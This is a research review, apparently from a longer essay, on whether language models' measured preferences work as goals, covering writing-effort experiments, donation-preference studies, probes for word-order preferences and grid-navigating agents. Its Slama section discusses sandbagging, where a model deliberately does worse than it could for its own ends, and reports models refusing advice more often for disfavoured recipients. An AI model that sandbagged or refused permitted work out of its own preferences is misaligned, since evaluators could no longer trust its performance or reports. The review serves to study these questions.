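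Models did write worse when the prize was a harmful outcome, such as research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. They had picked outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and did not measure how the models ranked them. But the models would presumably have ranked them near the bottom, so a strong enough dislike of an outcome may reduce effort even if liking an outcome doesn't increase it. The main experiment also hints at this. Favoured outcomes did best, at 57.3%, in the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, and the post suggests that this came from worse writing for unpopular policies.

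### Objections to the test

One objection is that the models may have realised that no sponsor existed. The post replies that the harmful prizes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did affect the writing, and that models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This is good evidence that the models didn't ignore the prizes, but weaker evidence that they believed the prizes were real. A model might write worse after reading about a bioweapon even if it thought the prize was invented.

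The quality of a model's writing may also be a poor measure of how much it wants a prize. A model that chooses directly between two outcomes gets the one it picks, whereas writing better in a competition only improves its odds of winning. Suppose the utility gap between two prizes is 2.2, which is about the average in the study, and extra effort would raise a model's chance of winning from 10% to 15%. The extra effort is then worth only 0.05 × 2.2 = 0.11 more when the model is competing for the prize it prefers. In the original direct choices, a utility gap of 0.11 between two outcomes would shift the chance of choosing the preferred one only a few percentage points above 50%. An agent that really wanted to save pandas might therefore show an effect too small for this experiment to detect.

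Developers also train models to do good work for users regardless of who benefits. Zhou and Ackerman first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, but even their strongest plea for effort did not raise the scores, apparently because the models were already doing their best. They switched to writing because the plea worked there. But the plea is an instruction, so following it shows only that a model can write better when told to. To write better in pursuit of a goal, an agent would have to work out for itself that better writing serves that goal.

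Zhou and Ackerman's study didn't include people either, so we can't tell how much better a person would write for pandas than for jellyfish in an imaginary competition. They seem right that preferences found by asking models to choose between outcomes do not reliably motivate better writing. They also suggest that such preferences are not necessarily a safety concern when they look misaligned. That is harder to accept, since a preference could do harm without affecting how hard a model works.

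### Where preferences do affect behaviour

Preferences have clearer effects when a model has to do what it chooses. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job and then had to do the version they chose. They chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as converting Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the two jobs required similar amounts of text. The difference was larger in more capable models. This answers the objection that nothing depended on the models' choices. But the models could only choose between two listed options, and the experiment did not test whether they would avoid tedium in other ways, such as cutting corners halfway through a long job.

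Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, when the models had to pick one of two tasks and carry it out, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work, as judged by a language model. A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* raised this as a counterexample. The reply was that a rating of motivation may be a prediction of how well the model will do the task, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the outcome.

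When Nahum and colleagues changed only how they introduced the task, their results looked more like Zhou and Ackerman's. A promise of $1,000 raised the models' ratings and made them more likely to choose the task, but such encouragement didn't consistently improve their work. Telling models that their effort was pointless made their work worse. That could reflect either a loss of motivation or obedience, because one of these prompts told the model there was no point in trying hard.

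In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues had five leading models compare 72 possible recipients of donations, and turned each model's answers into a ranking. They then used new conversations to test whether the ranking predicted several kinds of behaviour towards users.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
| --- | --- |
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
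| Dividing an imaginary $100,000 | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less favoured recipients in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to earn a donation | Slightly more accurate for favoured recipients in two models, slightly less in one, no clear difference in two |
| Longer tasks with software tools | No clear difference in any model |

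The correlations for advice are weaker evidence than they seem, because asking a model which charity it prefers is nearly the same as asking it which charity the user should support. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have invited the model to give its own opinion. The refusals are better evidence that preferences affect other behaviour, because a model that declines to advise isn't naming a favourite. When three of the models refused to advise on their most favoured recipients, they almost always said that the decision was personal, but they gave that reason in only 51% to 61% of refusals about their least favoured recipients.

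The effects on accuracy were tiny. In one of the two models that did better for favoured recipients, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least favoured recipient to 89.5% for the most favoured. The longer tasks, which included web research and hacking challenges, used only ten recipients per model, so Slama and colleagues could have missed small effects there.

Slama and colleagues were interested in these results because of sandbagging, which is when an AI system deliberately does worse than it could. A model is unlikely to sandbag for its own ends unless its preferences can affect its performance. They suggest two reasons why preferences mostly didn't affect performance. Training models to be helpful may suppress the effect, or the preferences may be associations picked up from text, which shape answers about charities but don't motivate anything. If helpfulness training is the reason, preferences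 should affect performance more in models with less of that training, or in tasks where it isn't clear what would help the user. If the preferences are only associations, the effect should remain weak in those cases too.

In another example, Abels and colleagues found that language models seemed to give more weight to their partners' payoffs and the environment in questionnaires than in games.

An interpretationist has to explain all of this behaviour together. The simplest account may be that these models favour some outcomes when they choose or advise, but do not pursue those outcomes in the rest of their work. A realist could say that a valuation drives the choices but does not affect the quality of the writing. Either way, a model's utilities do not show that it is trying to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

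### Preferences about word order

Representing the strength of a preference inside the network isn't enough for a goal either. English speakers usually say "men and women" rather than "women and men", and language models have learned many such habits. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 75 such pairs in eight languages and compared how often each order appears in large collections of web text with the probability that six models gave it. The models usually favoured the more common order but were less accurate about how strongly writers favour it.

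They then trained probes on one of the models, Qwen3-4B, to predict how lopsided the usage of each pair is, regardless of which order is more common. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.576 with the real figures, even for pairs the probe had not seen in any language. A probe that used only about 12 of the layer's 2,560 activations did nearly as well. Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the probabilities the model gave the two orders, mostly by making its preferences less extreme.

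In the steering experiment, adding large positive amounts of the direction made preferences less extreme, but adding negative amounts also weakened the preference for "men and women". If the direction measured strength, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects. A general disturbance could weaken preferences in both cases.

Even if the direction encodes preference strength, that would not show that the model has the goal of putting men before women in sentences. The model favours an order when it reaches that point in a sentence, but there is no evidence that it would choose one writing task over another, or steer a conversation, to use the phrase. A probe for preferences between tasks might also be detecting a graded tendency that takes effect only when the model has to choose. The steering experiments on Gemma suggest that its preference vector has wider effects, since it also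 changes how the model responds to a single request. But they did not test whether Gemma takes several steps to bring about something it favours.

### An agent that crosses a grid

Better evidence of a goal comes from a case where nobody has measured a value scale. In some of the grids that Arghal and colleagues gave to GPT-OSS-20B, a locked door blocked the way to the goal square. In every run, the model collected the key first and then reached the goal. The key was useful only for opening the door, so this is a simple case of doing one thing for the sake of another. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance.

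They also looked for the goal inside the network. A small nonlinear probe recovered what each square contained about 70% of the time. Even on grids 15 squares wide, its estimate of the goal's location was less than two squares off on average. They used other probes to look for plans. After the model had reasoned about its move, a probe identified that move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, a probe correctly predicted all five of its next moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

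The decoded maps help explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the decoded map. This suggests that the model often moved sensibly toward the goal, given an inaccurate internal map. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, since two of the four possible moves can be equally good in open space. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes found. When Arghal and colleagues replaced its activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, its moves changed only if the activations were replaced at every layer at once.

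None of this required a measure of how much the model favoured reaching the goal. An agent with only one goal has nothing to weigh it against, so it can act on a representation of where the goal is and how to get there. It may still prefer some routes more strongly than others, but these preferences wouldn't measure how much it wants to reach the goal, just as the Go program's estimates of its chance of winning don't measure how much it wants to win.

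In a follow-up study, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did try to estimate values, using the same model on a single grid with a key and a door. They assumed that the value of each state of the grid was a weighted sum of the model's activations, and chose the weights so that the model's moves would usually lead to states with higher values. The fitted values predicted only 29% of moves in new states using activations from before the model reasoned, and 45% using activations from afterwards. By contrast, a probe on the activations from before reasoning identified without error whether the agent had the key.

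They combined the fitted values with the model's decoded beliefs to calculate what they call the belief–action gap, which is how much worse the chosen move is than the best move given those beliefs. Suppose a probe suggests that the model thinks it is in the corridor with probability 0.8 and in the storeroom with probability 0.2, and the next states have these values:

| Move | Value if in the corridor | Value if in the storeroom | Average |
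| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Right | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |

If the model moves right, the gap is 4.0 − 2.8 = 1.2. If it knew where it was, it could get 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average, which is 2 more than the 4.0. The calculation therefore separates the loss from acting against one's own beliefs from the loss from being unsure of the facts. In the experiment, reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the decoded beliefs became less certain.

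Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures come from how the model turns information into action rather than from missing information. The values predict fewer than half of the agent's moves, but this is weak evidence for that conclusion, because those may be the wrong values. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it, which is more direct evidence. Copying the reasoning from one decision into another usually made the model choose the move that went with the copied reasoning, whereas editing its activations had limited effects. Even an accurate value scale inside this network might therefore predict its actions poorly, unless the scale also affected its reasoning.

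### Trading off several goals

Most agents have more than one goal, so Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, proposes that realists should require mechanisms for stable trade-offs between goals. Shea treats this as a matter of degree, so a system is more of an agent if it is better at achieving each of its goals or has better mechanisms for making them work together.

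Suppose a language agent books travel and has two goals, to save money and to save time. It buys a cheap ticket for a slow train, pays a fee to switch to a fast one, then pays another fee to switch back. Each switch serves one of its goals, and the agent may be very good at finding the right train for that goal. But the traveller ends up back on the slow train, having paid two fees. Shea adds that this danger grows as an agent's ways of choosing actions become more complex, and that a good deal of incoherence is normal in people.

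A common value scale would solve the agent's problem. An agent that valued an hour at £20 would pay £30 extra to save two hours but not to save one. But a fixed order of priorities, like that of the tenant who always puts location first, would also prevent the switching, and so would a rule against changing a ticket after buying it. Neither includes an exchange rate between money and time. So Shea's argument gives a realist good reason to look for something that stabilises trade-offs, but doesn't show that it has to be a scale.

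A scale could also help predict what the agent will do when its goals conflict. An observer who knew only that the agent wanted to save both money and time could not predict which train it would book when the cheaper one was slower. Knowing that it trades money for time at £20 an hour would let the observer predict many of these choices. The preference strengths that researchers have measured in language models would be more useful if they similarly predicted how a model balances two goals during a long task.

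### Which goal an agent is pursuing

An inner scale may leave it unclear what an agent's goals are. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor probes can settle this objectively. Besides the problem of how finely to describe a goal, they point out that goals depend partly on the world outside the agent. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. Someone could still describe the mouse as looking for cheese, since that is what it usually finds, even though a probe would detect only a representation of something yellow.

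Reading an inner scale could help researchers predict what an agent will do without settling what its goal "really" is. They could compare how highly the mouse valued a yellow block and a white cheese, and predict which one it would approach. For a language model, they could check whether a dislike of phishing emails extends to a harmless email that looks like phishing, or to a scam that looks like an ordinary invoice.

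Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples also seem to favour looking inside the agent. They imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one mouse walks away, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and neither the other mouse nor an observer can tell which from that move. A high inner value for the cheese, together with a correct representation of where it is, would point towards a bluff.

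Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger case when they doubt that every goal has its own representation. They cite Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who recorded neurons in mice and found that they tracked the animal's progress through a task whose goals could change. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. If they are right, a probe for a particular goal could find nothing in an agent that reliably achieves it.

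Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting AI agents in realistic simulations with other agents and watching for features such as persistence, without first deciding what the goals are. This would supply evidence that choices between listed options can't, because an agent would have to keep acting over time and adapt to others. They acknowledge that people may later use AI systems in ways the simulation didn't cover. Evidence about an agent's internal workings would be most useful in those cases.

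### Four cases

An observer can predict different things about an agent depending on whether its choices are coherent and whether an inner scale affects them. The table shows the four combinations.

| | Inner scale that affects choice | No inner scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Coherent choices** | Choices that involve new options, and which choices will change together if one option gains or loses value | Choices among familiar options while conditions stay much the same |
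| **Incoherent choices** | What the agent would tend to choose if whatever distorts its choices went away | Choices in situations very like those already observed |

The calculating machine and the table machine both made coherent choices, but when the apples rotted, only the calculating machine adjusted all its choices about them. Two travel-booking agents could differ in the same way. If strikes made flights unreliable, an agent with an inner scale should book fewer flights on every route, while one with separate habits might stop booking flights to Paris but keep booking them to Rome.

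An agent with a scale can also make incoherent choices, perhaps because it often books whichever ticket is listed first. Utilities fitted to its choices would then predict them badly. An observer who could read the scale would know what the agent was likely to choose if someone corrected this bias, which the choices alone might not reveal. This works only if the scale affects the choices, and the CoinRun critic's value estimates did not seem to affect the agent's.

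An agent with neither a scale nor coherent choices may favour trains for business trips, flights for holidays and something else for family visits. An observer could predict its choice of transport only for trips like those it has already booked. The same agent might still rebook whenever a train was cancelled, find a bus when there were no trains, and get the traveller to the right city every time. Its behaviour would be goal-directed, and an observer could predict where the traveller would end up but not how they would get there. An agent with a perfect scale for tickets might do none of this and only pick the best ticket when shown a list. To tell which kind of agent they have, researchers would have to cancel the train and see what it does.
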